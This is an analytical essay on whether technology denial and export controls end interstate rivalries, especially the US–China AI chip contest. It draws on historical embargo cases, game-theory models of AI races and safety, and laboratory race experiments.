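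Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz, who helped compile the longest list of rivalries, argue that a rivalry settles early into a stable level of hostility and that it usually takes a political shock, such as a world war, to disrupt that pattern. But a shock is easy to find after a rivalry has ended. The two world wars and the end of the Cold War, with ten years allowed after each for its effects, cover 44 years of the twentieth century. Even if rivalries had ended at random times during the century, more than two-fifths would appear to have ended because of a shock.

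A shock can also make a rivalry worse. *Disasters and the Dynamics of Interstate Rivalry* (Lee, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) argues that natural disasters are more likely to increase conflict between rivals than to bring peace. *How Rivalries End* (Thompson, Ganguly and Rasler, 2013) treats a shock as only the first step. It examines 32 attempts to wind down rivalries in ten trouble spots, including the Middle East, South Asia and Korea. Successful attempts also required leaders to change their view of the adversary, the adversary to respond to conciliatory signals, and both sides to keep up the effort afterwards. Outside pressure can supply the shock, but it makes it harder for leaders to change their view.

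### Economic trouble and secure leaders

The best statistical support for the idea that pressure can end a rivalry comes from *The politics of peace* (Clary 2015), an MIT doctoral thesis. Clary argues that an economic crisis makes leaders reconsider a rivalry they would otherwise have continued, but that they can change course only if nobody else in the government is strong enough to block them. He tested the theory on more than 100 rivalries since the Second World War, 67 of which had ended. Rivalries were more than three times as likely to end when a crisis occurred under a leader who faced no such opponents.

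If a rivalry had a 3 percent chance of ending each year in unfavourable conditions and a 9 percent chance in favourable ones, its chance of ending within a decade would be 26 percent in unfavourable conditions and 61 percent in favourable ones. That would be a large effect, but about four in ten rivalries would still survive ten years of the conditions the theory describes as favourable.

The theory applies whether or not the rival caused the crisis. The crisis could come from debt, a bad harvest or a fall in the price of oil, which leaders cannot easily blame on the enemy. Clary's result is therefore good evidence that hardship can lead to a settlement, but weaker evidence that an embargo can.

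His second condition can also help or hinder a settlement, because a leader who is secure at home can accept one or refuse it. Xi Jinping has few opponents in his government who could block a settlement. But Tor Egil Førland, a historian of the Western embargo, concluded in 1993 that economic warfare was "impotent" against a confident and ruthless elite with a firm grip on the army. *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* (Kline and Hwang, 2021), a literature survey for a Georgetown University research centre, summarises Førland's argument.

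Cox thinks economic trouble has to coincide with a failure abroad for a rivalry to end. He argues that the two failures together strengthen the doves in a government and make it harder for hawks to challenge them. He tested this with pairs of rivalries that shared one state. Egypt and Syria both lost to Israel in 1967, and both then moderated their policies, but Egypt signed a peace treaty in 1979 and Syria never did. Peru settled with Chile in the 1920s, but its dispute with Ecuador lasted into the 1990s, partly because Peru had already obtained much of the land it wanted from Colombia. In his cases, the combination appears to be necessary for ending a rivalry, but it was not sufficient.

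*Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) offers a related explanation, that rivalries end when leaders come to depend on different groups to stay in power. An embargo could end a rivalry this way by hurting the groups that support a leader. But it could also enrich the firms that replace the missing imports and give them an interest in keeping the rivalry going.

### American oil and Japan, 1941

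In five well-known cases, one state pressured another or cut it off from something it needed. The cases differed in how much the pressure hurt the target, whether it had a substitute and whether it could accept the terms on offer.

| Case | Did it hurt? | Substitute | Acceptable way out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American oil embargo on Japan, 1941 | Severely | Only by conquest | No | War |
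| British shipbuilding against Germany, to 1912 | Yes | A larger army | At sea only | Naval race eased, rivalry continued |
| Soviet withdrawal of nuclear help from China, 1959–60 | Yes | Chinese scientists and equipment already delivered | No | Chinese bomb in 1964 |
| American pressure over Japanese chips, 1986–87 | Yes | None | Yes | Settlement |
| American satellite export rules, from 1999 | Little | European and Chinese suppliers | None on offer | American firms lost sales |

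In 1941 the United States supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil imports, according to Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"*. The United States had ended its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940 and then restricted exports of one material after another. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, which put them within reach of Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. Washington froze Japanese assets on 25 July and stopped oil exports to Japan. That September, Japan's war minister told students to economise because of the embargo, according to an address held by JACAR, a Japanese digital archive.

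Japan used about 32 million barrels of oil in 1941 and made only about 3 million barrels of synthetic fuel a year, according to CIMSEC, a website on maritime security. It had about 54 million barrels in storage, including 29 million for the navy. Without imports, that stock would run out in less than two years, so leaders who thought they might have to fight had a strong reason to do it soon.

Japan had tried and failed to buy more oil from the Dutch East Indies, so its remaining way to replace American oil was to seize the wells there. Washington's terms for lifting the embargo required Japan to give up the conquests in China it had been fighting for since 1937. Japan decided on war on 1 December 1941. The US Army historian Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, calls it one of the best-documented decisions of its kind.

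Mazarr uses the Japanese case to warn against trying to force change on China. In *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, Marks (2023) gives export controls much of the credit for the West's victory over Moscow, but accepts that the earlier controls on Japan were critical in setting the conditions for Pearl Harbor. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) explain more generally why weaker states may prefer to start a war when others constrain their economies.

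The embargo also has defenders. McCormack and Pascoe, as summarised by Kline and Hwang, argue that sanctions can prevent wars by destroying the target's military power before the balance shifts, and they include prewar Japan among their examples. They say critics should consider what the target would have done without sanctions. If Japan had kept buying American oil, it might have attacked a year or two later with more fuel, or it might have stayed bogged down in China. The embargo left Japan short of fuel but did not prevent war with the United States.

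Kline and Hwang also describe a study by Peter Liberman, which found that trade-dependent states have a strong incentive to seize resource-rich territory if they expect a long war that cuts off their trade. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, is a modern parallel, but a chip factory is much harder to take over than an oil well because it depends on foreign machines, materials and software that the owner's allies would stop supplying.

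### German battleships and the Chinese bomb

Germany began building a large battle fleet under laws of 1898 and 1900, and Britain responded by outbuilding it. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. In 1908 Germany increased its programme to four large ships a year, and in 1909 Britain decided to build eight. Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty, told Parliament in March 1912 that Britain would lay down two ships for every one that Germany added to its programme. He also promised to slow down if Germany did.

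The naval race with Britain strained German finances, and a quarrel over new taxes helped bring down the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, in 1909. The naval budget fell from about 55 percent of the army's in 1911 to about a third in 1913, mostly because army spending rose sharply while naval spending barely changed. Germany would probably have wanted the army increases anyway, because Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905 and the Balkan wars had weakened Germany's friends. British shipbuilding had made the navy a poor investment, and the Russian threat gave Germany a reason to spend on the army instead.

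Early in 1913 Germany's naval minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, indicated that he could accept sixteen British battleships for every ten German ones. This is as clear a case as any of a follower easing out of one technological contest. The two countries could not reach a broader settlement because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a continental war. In August 1914 Germany's expanded army invaded Belgium, and Britain entered the war.

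China's atomic bomb is a case of denial between allies who were becoming rivals. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb and the technical data to make one. It broke the promise in June 1959, while it was pursuing a nuclear test ban with the West and had grown wary of Mao's willingness to risk war over Taiwan. In the summer of 1960 it recalled its experts from China. China could not turn to the West, either. During the Korean War, as Marks recounts, the United States and its allies had imposed stricter export controls on China than on the Soviet Union.

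The Chinese named the bomb project 596, after June 1959, the month of the Soviet refusal. The refusal came during a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and in 1961 some leaders wanted to slow the work. According to a much-repeated story, the foreign minister, Chen Yi, replied that China should build the bomb even if it had to pawn its trousers. China tested an atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later.

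The Soviet Union withdrew its nuclear aid to China too late for this to be a good test of denial. By 1960 it had trained Chinese scientists and delivered much of the equipment for the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which made the uranium for China's 1964 nuclear test. The Soviet refusal to supply a working sample bomb probably still delayed China, though nobody knows by how much. It also deepened a quarrel between the two countries that became a rivalry and lasted until 1989.

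The Chinese bomb is strong evidence that denial can make a government more determined, but weak evidence that China can replace the chips it cannot buy. A country that wants a bomb needs a few devices that work, whatever they cost. A poor state can manage this by giving one project its best scientists and first claim on everything else, much as the Leningrad shipyard did with its imported machines. Training AI models takes very large numbers of advanced chips, at a price the country's companies can afford.

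### Japanese chips and American satellites

By the mid-1980s Japanese firms had driven most American companies out of the market for memory chips. Kline and Hwang recall that many American observers feared Japan would turn its commercial strength into military power. In a September 1986 agreement with the United States, Japan promised to stop its firms from selling chips too cheaply. A secret side letter set out the expectation that foreign firms' share of the Japanese chip market would rise from about a tenth to 20 percent within five years. In April 1987 Reagan decided that Japan was not keeping its word and imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. Foreign firms reached the 20 percent share at the end of 1992.

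Japan relied on the United States for defence and as its largest export market, and could not replace it in either role. Washington also made a demand with a numerical target, which Japan could meet without endangering its government. The dispute was between two allies over market shares, so it was not a rivalry in the strict sense. The semiconductor agreement did not fully achieve its commercial aims. It kept memory prices high, which helped Samsung and other South Korean firms enter the market.

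The satellite case began when American companies launched their satellites on Chinese rockets. After two of them, Loral and Hughes, passed sensitive technical information to China, Congress moved control of satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department's munitions list, effective in 1999. Commercial communications satellites then came under the same export rules as weapons.

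Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, reports that the American share of the world's commercial satellite market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. He blames American export rules that took effect in 1999 and says they strengthened European competitors. Starting the comparison in 1995 exaggerates the effect of the rules, and the telecommunications crash of 2000–01 also disrupted the market. But European companies did take advantage of the rules. Thales Alenia Space sold satellites without American parts, so China could launch them on its own rockets. The American share later recovered to about half, which Merton attributes to changes in policy on commercial space ventures.

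Kline and Hwang conclude that unilateral controls are futile when a buyer can easily get the same technology from an allied country. Førland proposed a more general test: the best goods to withhold are those that are relatively most expensive for the buyer to make at home. Communications satellites fail this test when the buyer can get them from Europe, while oil passed it in Japan's case. The most advanced chips should also pass, as long as the few countries that make them and their machinery act together. On this reasoning, the experience with satellite rules is a reason to doubt controls that the United States imposes alone, but it has little bearing on a joint embargo.

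### Why the famous cases mislead

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war. These cases don't establish a 75 percent chance of war, because the list can easily omit challenges that fizzled out, which may not look like threats to displace anyone.

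Embargoes have the same problem. Suppose 5 of every 100 embargoes lead to war, and historians remember all 5 but only one in ten of the rest. They would remember 14 or 15 embargoes, about a third of which led to war, when the true rate was one in twenty. The oil embargo on Japan is well known because Pearl Harbor followed. Cox complains that most case studies of war and peace leave out the occasions when nothing happened, so he paired each settlement with a failure.

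Large datasets reduce this bias but do not remove it. The best-known study of sanctions, by Gary Hufbauer and three colleagues, covers 174 cases from the First World War to 2000. They judged that sanctions at least partly succeeded in 34 percent of them, and did better when the aims were narrow than when the goal was to change a regime or weaken a military. The count leaves out cases where the threat of sanctions was enough, and it may credit sanctions with concessions that the target would have made anyway. Kline and Hwang write that Morgan and Schwebach's model implies sanctions make little difference to the outcome in most cases.

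Lists of rivalries leave out some cases where pressure may have worked. One of Bennett's lists requires five militarised disputes over 25 years, so statistics based on it omit any contest in which pressure persuaded the challenger to back down after a decade. The lists also leave out every contest that stayed commercial, including the dispute over Japanese chips.

To avoid these biases, a researcher would have to list every case in which one state withheld an important technology from a rival, and trace what happened next. Five cases chosen because people remember them cannot do this. They also differ in too many ways at once. Japan had no substitute for what America supplied when it settled in 1987, and when it attacked in 1941 it could get one only by going to war. But by 1987 Japan was also a rich democracy and an American ally, and Washington was asking it for market share, not to give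 up an empire.

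## What game models predict when one side is held back

Japan went to war over oil in 1941 and signed an agreement over chips in 1986, but the two cases differed in too many ways for history alone to show which difference mattered. Game theorists instead build a simplified contest and change one condition at a time. They give each side a few choices, put a number on each outcome and look for an equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Because the numbers are mostly invented, the models are poor forecasts. They are more useful for finding what an argument depends on. The claim that a rival will give up when held back depends on conditions that the pressure itself can change.

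### When a follower drops out

Economists first studied the question by modeling firms racing for a patent. Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole published an influential model in 1983, and Christopher Harris and John Vickers followed in 1985 and 1987. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) review this work in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and note that the firms in these models watch each other's progress, and that a firm can become discouraged when it falls behind.

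Suppose a patent is worth 100 and finishing the research would cost each firm another 40. If progress is steady and the leader can match any burst of effort, a follower that stays in pays 40 and loses anyway. It does better to quit, and the leader can then slow down. Even a small lead is enough if the follower can see that it will never catch up. This is the best theoretical support for the hope that denying a rival compute and chips can end a technology contest, because the rival would quit without having to run out of resources or change its goals.

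Real followers may still have some chance of winning, and losing may cost them more than the prize. A follower then stays in if

chance of winning × (value of winning + harm from losing) > cost of staying in

When losing does no further harm, the follower in this example needs at least a 40 percent chance of winning to justify continuing. It might have that chance if a new method could let it leapfrog the leader, as China did in electric cars. It might also overestimate its chance, because a follower that cannot see its rival's progress may think the two are level when it is hopelessly behind. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) write in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that states that learn they are far behind may cede the prize, while those that overestimate a rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety.

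Harm from losing matters most between hostile states, where the effect of export controls can depend on how the follower's leaders interpret them. Suppose the harm from losing is 300, so the follower should continue with any chance of winning above 10 percent. Export controls then raise its remaining costs from 40 to 60 and cut its chance of winning from 20 percent to 12. It now needs 15 percent to continue, so it quits. But if the controls also convince its leaders that the other side means to keep them down for good, and the harm from losing rises to 500, the threshold falls back to 10 percent and the follower stays in.

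### How a lead buys caution

A follower can lead the front-runner to take fewer precautions even if the follower never wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

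Suppose the teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, and accepting defeat is worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to challenge if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that does not invite a challenge, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and his co-authors state this result without showing the algebra, but it follows from their payoffs.

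| | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Controls lengthen the lead | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Enmity rises in proportion | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Enmity rises to its maximum | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

In the model, controls make the leader safer only if they increase its lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. The model leaves out enmity above 1, where a state would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory.

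The model assumes that the winner gains nothing by finishing early, so it predicts that a leader will give up at least its whole lead for safety unless it is already completely safe. Amodei suggested that American developers with a two-year lead might spend six months of it on safety, about a quarter. A leader that also wants profits or military power sooner would be less cautious than the model predicts. The prediction about the follower is even more speculative, though *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that lagging participants in a laboratory race tended to choose the unsafe option more.

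Governments could also try to reduce enmity directly. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add to the Armstrong model a pledge that the winner will give part of its prize to good causes. Suppose enmity is 1 and the winner must give away half the prize, to causes that its rivals consider 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls to 0.625, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. This supports Amodei's combination of blocking chips and offering to share the benefits, provided that the rival believes the offer. Bova and his co-authors acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its pledge.

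### Making compute dearer

Armstrong's model treats the lead as given, but chip controls change it by making compute scarcer and dearer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let players buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. In their model

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

odds of avoiding disaster = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

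The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. If a player halves its compute for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(θβ − α). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds rise by 41 percent if θ is 2 and fall by 16 percent if θ is 0.5. The odds rise whenever θ is greater than α/β. The same condition applies when identical players each make their best choice: a price rise for all of them reduces the danger if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

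Jensen and his co-authors do not directly model export controls, which raise the price of compute for only one side, but they do examine what happens when one player's price stays fixed and the other's falls. Unless θ is low, cheaper compute for the second player at first makes a disaster more likely. Once it is so cheap that the other player can barely compete, the favoured player can focus on safety and the risk falls towards zero. The initial rise in risk suggests, in reverse, that making a rival's compute more expensive can help, at least when safety is hard to maintain as performance grows.

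When θ is low, widening the gap does harm because it leads the weaker player to cut corners to keep up, when neither player had much reason to before. Favouring the more careful side can also be a mistake. In some of the paper's examples, helping the player that fears disaster more leads its careless rival to neglect safety, and the careful player cannot make up the difference. Anyone who defends the controls by saying that American laboratories are more careful must therefore also argue that Chinese ones will not respond this way.

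These results were checked by solving the model for many sets of numbers, not proved in general. Players in the model also cannot leave the race, so it cannot show whether more expensive compute would make a follower give up.

### The dangerous middle distance

A follower may have a third option, which is to gamble on a risky technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states will use a new technology before learning how to limit its risks. If hostility is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up, so holding it back makes everyone safer. But a highly hostile laggard that is fairly close to the leader will cut corners for a chance to win, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. By this reasoning, the worst result of export controls would be a hostile rival that has fallen behind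 but can still win by taking risks.

A longer lead can also make an agreement harder to reach. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). A state that races moves faster but accepts a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins. The model also includes the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm a disaster would do, and uncertainty about who can build the technology.

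Formulas from Roussel and co-authors show how a lead changes each state's incentives. In a winner-takes-all race where uncertainty is 0.2 and a disaster is as bad as winning is good, two level states each prefer to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust. If one state gains a lead of 0.2, it prefers to pause whatever its rival does, but the follower prefers to race even if the leader pauses. Roussel and co-authors call this outcome "Subversion". The follower would join a pause only if it thought a disaster was about 1.6 times as bad as winning was good.

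The calculated chance of disaster is 6.6 percent, compared with 15 percent in a mutual race and zero in a mutual pause, which the lead has made unattainable.

### When the leader slows down and when it rushes

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any time. The safe level of technology rises at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm passes that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leader holds back. In between, either outcome can be an equilibrium.

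The condition for pacing to pay is simple if the risk beyond the safe level is constant. Both firms do better by keeping step with safety than by racing when

yearly risk of disaster > (1 − g) × (growth in both firms' profits when both race)

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If racing raises profits by 20 percent a year and safety advances at half the top speed, the threshold is 10 percent a year. Even then, each firm must resist speeding up alone.

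In the pacing equilibrium, the firm behind always races until it catches up. The leader advances somewhat beyond what is safe, then pauses until it is safe to continue or its rival catches up. Holding the follower back would lengthen that pause and reduce the danger. But this depends on the assumption that only the most advanced system is dangerous. If a careless follower could cause a disaster with a weaker system, its racing would be dangerous long before it caught up. Pacing also becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

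Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic. Suppose deploying a powerful AI costs 10, the prize is worth 60, and there is an even chance of a disaster in which each side loses 100. A state that deploys first expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30. A state that lets its rival deploy expects −50, because it shares the disaster and gets none of the prize. It therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss. If each side would lose 1,000 in the disaster instead, the expected payoffs are −480 and −500, and the state still deploys, because its expected loss from the disaster is the same whichever side deploys.

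In this model, a state that believes it is more careful than its rival has a stronger reason to rush, and that reason grows as the possible disaster gets worse. If the state puts its own chance of success at 60 percent and its rival's at 50, deploying first is better by 36 when a disaster means a loss of 100, and by 126 when it means a loss of 1,000.

The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will deploy. If neither state deployed, both would get zero, which is better than any of the negative figures. Tan defends the assumption by describing a race already under way, in which a state expects its opponent to go ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond to each other's restraint, so the size of the disaster matters again. The disagreement is mostly about whether rivals expect restraint to be returned, and export controls could strengthen or weaken that expectation. Tan accepts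 that a leader could safely wait if monitoring confirmed that its rival would be unable to deploy for a long time. But he warns that a laggard who saw the leader about to finish might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

### The treaty clock

Monitoring is also the difficulty with a negotiated pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower six months behind a leader. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's discoveries, which he calls diffusion. (Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, would be one channel.) If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and must increasingly rely on itself. In a simplified version with steady research, it catches up after

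T = ln(1 + u) / δ months

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If diffusion is four times as fast as its own research, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. In Gan's main scenario, closing a six-month lead takes 12 months.

If both countries pause but keep installing chips, so that compute doubles every six months, the gap between their models stays the same. But a follower that secretly restarts later has more compute and can catch up faster. It would need 12 months at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months after 12 months of compliance, and 5.74 months after 24. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to detect the cheating and respond.

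Gan calculates when the treaty fails by comparing what monitoring costs with what it protects. In his example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Cheating is unattractive if inspectors would detect it at a monthly rate of at least

ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ months needed to catch up = 0.383 ÷ months needed to catch up

Each country gains 1.5 from the treaty, and monitoring at a detection rate of 1 a month would reduce its payoff by 27, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056. The treaty needs a rate that high once catching up takes 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, so it can last only until then. Halving the loss from monitoring extends the treaty to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents a treaty from starting. If compute doubled every three months, the treaty could last only until month 10.9.

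Hardware limits on the follower help in this model, though less than secrecy does. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. If the leader used the extra time to pause longer on its own, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 29 percent to 24 percent with the hardware limit and to 18 percent with less diffusion. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, even if it started six months behind and copied nothing, and no treaty would then be possible at the baseline cost of monitoring.

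But a country that expects to lose an open race gains less from a treaty that preserves the leader's position. Gan's main example gives each country half of the control that the winner of a race would have. If the leader would get 55 percent, the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60 percent it falls to month 2.9. Chip controls could therefore lengthen the warning time but also, by improving the leader's odds, give the follower more reason to cheat. Salib objects on the same basis to a deal that leaves China permanently second.

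### Why a declining state may strike first

A state that expects to fall behind for good has another reason to distrust a deal. Suppose two states are dividing something that yields 10 a year for ten years. One of them could start a war today with an even chance of taking all of it, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, so war is worth 40 to that state. In a year its chance of winning will have fallen to 10 percent, and war would be worth slightly less than zero. If its rival gave it 4.5 a year for ten years, it would get 45 and the rival would keep 55, so both would do better than by fighting. But after the first year the rival would have no reason to keep its promise. The declining state can count on at most the first year's 10, which is less than the 40 it expects from war, so it attacks.

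Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can cause a war between two well-informed governments that would both prefer a lasting bargain. Japan's position in 1941 was similar, because an embargo had left its navy with a shrinking stock of oil and a lower chance of winning each month. A rival that is steadily falling further behind has reason to act early, while one facing a stable gap does not.

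Believing that the winner of an AI race would gain a decisive military advantage would give states a reason to race. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it would also lead rational states to see a competitor's superintelligence project as a threat requiring military intervention. They conclude that states should prefer mutual restraint and can achieve it if each can trust the other. Fudenberg and Koh cite work on how the United States and China could sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres.

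These arguments are much weaker if the advantage from winning is modest or temporary. A state that can catch up later, or tolerate second place, has little reason to start a war. Before 1914, Germany could accept a smaller navy than Britain's partly because it could still spend on its army. An embargo is therefore most likely to provoke an attack when it works well, its target sees no other way to catch up, and losing looks permanent.

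One way round the commitment problem is a bargain that both sides always have a reason to keep. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Neither has to rely on a single promise, because the leader has something to offer later and the laggard has something to lose. Jensen and colleagues, summarising the result, say that the leader has an incentive to share if the two are not too close in capability. A moderate lead might therefore make such a pact possible, provided that the leader is willing to give up some of its advantage.

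### What nobody has measured

Researchers can estimate how many months American models lead Chinese ones and how quickly compute is growing. No one has measured most of the other quantities in these models, and several have no agreed unit.

| Quantity | Value in the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity, in Armstrong and colleagues | 0.5 and 1 in the plotted examples | Chosen for illustration |
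| Risk of disaster from racing, in Roussel and colleagues | 15% | Surveys of AI researchers |
| Loss of safety as performance rises (θ), in Jensen and colleagues | A range of values | Chosen for illustration |
| Share of the follower's initial progress due to diffusion, in Gan | 81% | Implied by an assumed lead and catch-up time |
| Risk of catastrophe at full speed, in Gan | 75% | A published scenario's judgement |
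| Value of winning and cost of monitoring, in Gan | 4 and 27 | Chosen for illustration |

The most serious gap is in what is known about enmity, because the sign of the result can depend on it. To use Armstrong's formula, a researcher would need to know how bad Chinese and American leaders consider a rival's success compared with a disaster, and how much the controls have changed that comparison. Leaders have no reason to reveal this honestly, and they may make threatening speeches to look more determined than they are.

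Almost as little is known about how much capability a developer must give up for safety. A lead of 0.2 in that model means the leader is ahead by a fifth of the capability it would have to give up to be completely safe. Nobody knows how many months of development that is, so even an exact measurement of the lead in months would not give a value for Δ. Jensen and colleagues could cite only limited evidence on how safety improves with compute, including a finding that helpfulness and harmlessness in language models improve similarly with model size. That bears on α and β, but not on how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe with each gain in performance.

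According to Tan, neither the cost of a catastrophe nor the probability of avoiding one can be observed in practice. A government must act on its beliefs about them, and its rival must guess what those beliefs are. Researchers could learn something about these beliefs from a government's choices, such as how much it spends on monitoring or whether it slows a project after an accident. But the same choice could reflect fear of disaster, confidence in its lead or lack of money.

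## How people behave in experiments when they fall behind

In the game models, a country held back by chip controls might quit the race or gamble on a dangerous shortcut. Experimenters have looked for both responses by having volunteers race for small sums of money. Those who fall behind do quit, but usually later than theory predicts. The evidence that they turn reckless is weaker, and much of it comes from one experiment designed to test something else.

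### How far behind people have to be before they quit

Economists call a weaker competitor's tendency to cut its effort the discouragement effect. In *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, March and Sahm (2016) describe the evidence for it as mixed.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran 470 races among 94 people. Two people competed in each race to reach 16 points first. The prize was worth five Canadian dollars, and the loser still had to pay for the points they had bought. In each round, both players could see the score and could buy nothing, buy one point, or buy two points for four times the price of one. If both bought something, each also received a free point, which represented what rivals learn from each other's research.

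In this race, theory says that a player two or more points behind should stop at once. Many followers kept going:

| Points behind | Bought nothing | Bought one point | Bought two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 4 | 53% | 16% | 31% |

Players five or more points behind bought nothing 94 percent of the time. When the gap was smaller, leaders fought back. Those two points ahead bought two more points 73 percent of the time, although in theory they could have coasted. Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time, so chasing them rarely worked. Participants played closer to the theory in the second half of each session, so some of their persistence came from inexperience. Governments get no practice races, so the earlier behaviour is a better guide to how they would act.

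A follower who had just received a free point invested about one unit more, on a scale from zero to two, than one who had not. Only players who had invested in the previous round could receive the point, so this partly compares people who were still trying with people who had already quit. The difference is therefore not clear evidence that cutting a follower off from the leader's discoveries discourages it.

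In that experiment, players knew exactly how much progress an investment would produce. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) tested a race in which luck also mattered, using the model from Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In that model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. Zizzo's participants mostly did not behave this way. Leaders invested no more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not become a one-player contest as the gap widened. Luck may explain the difference, because it gives a follower who is moderately behind a real chance of winning. AI research is probably closer to Zizzo's race, since nobody knows in advance how much progress a given amount of compute will produce.

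People also overspend in contests generally. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed many contest experiments and found that in the median experiment, people spent 72 percent more than theory predicts. He suggests that some people value winning for its own sake and that others misjudge their chances. If governments behave the same way, a strategy meant to impose costs on a rival would make it spend more than theory predicts, but a strategy that relies on the rival quitting would take longer to work.

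An unequal start can also make cooperation harder. Kassab and Xie describe an earlier experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to invest cooperatively. Players were more likely to cooperate when they started level than when one started ahead, though they tended to stop as they neared the finish. This fits the worry that a long American lead would leave China with less reason to accept a deal.

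### A race with a dangerous shortcut

In the patent races, a follower could spend more or less but could not take a dangerous risk to catch up. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han added that option in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people recruited online and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half.

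Choosing Unsafe also paid more immediately. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each additional round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race:

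risk of a setback = maximum risk × (Unsafe moves ÷ rounds played)

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a 60 percent maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds faced a 20 percent risk.

Under these rules, a player could gain a lot by taking a small risk. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize and could expect 103 units, with a setback risk of about 7 percent when the maximum risk was 60 percent.

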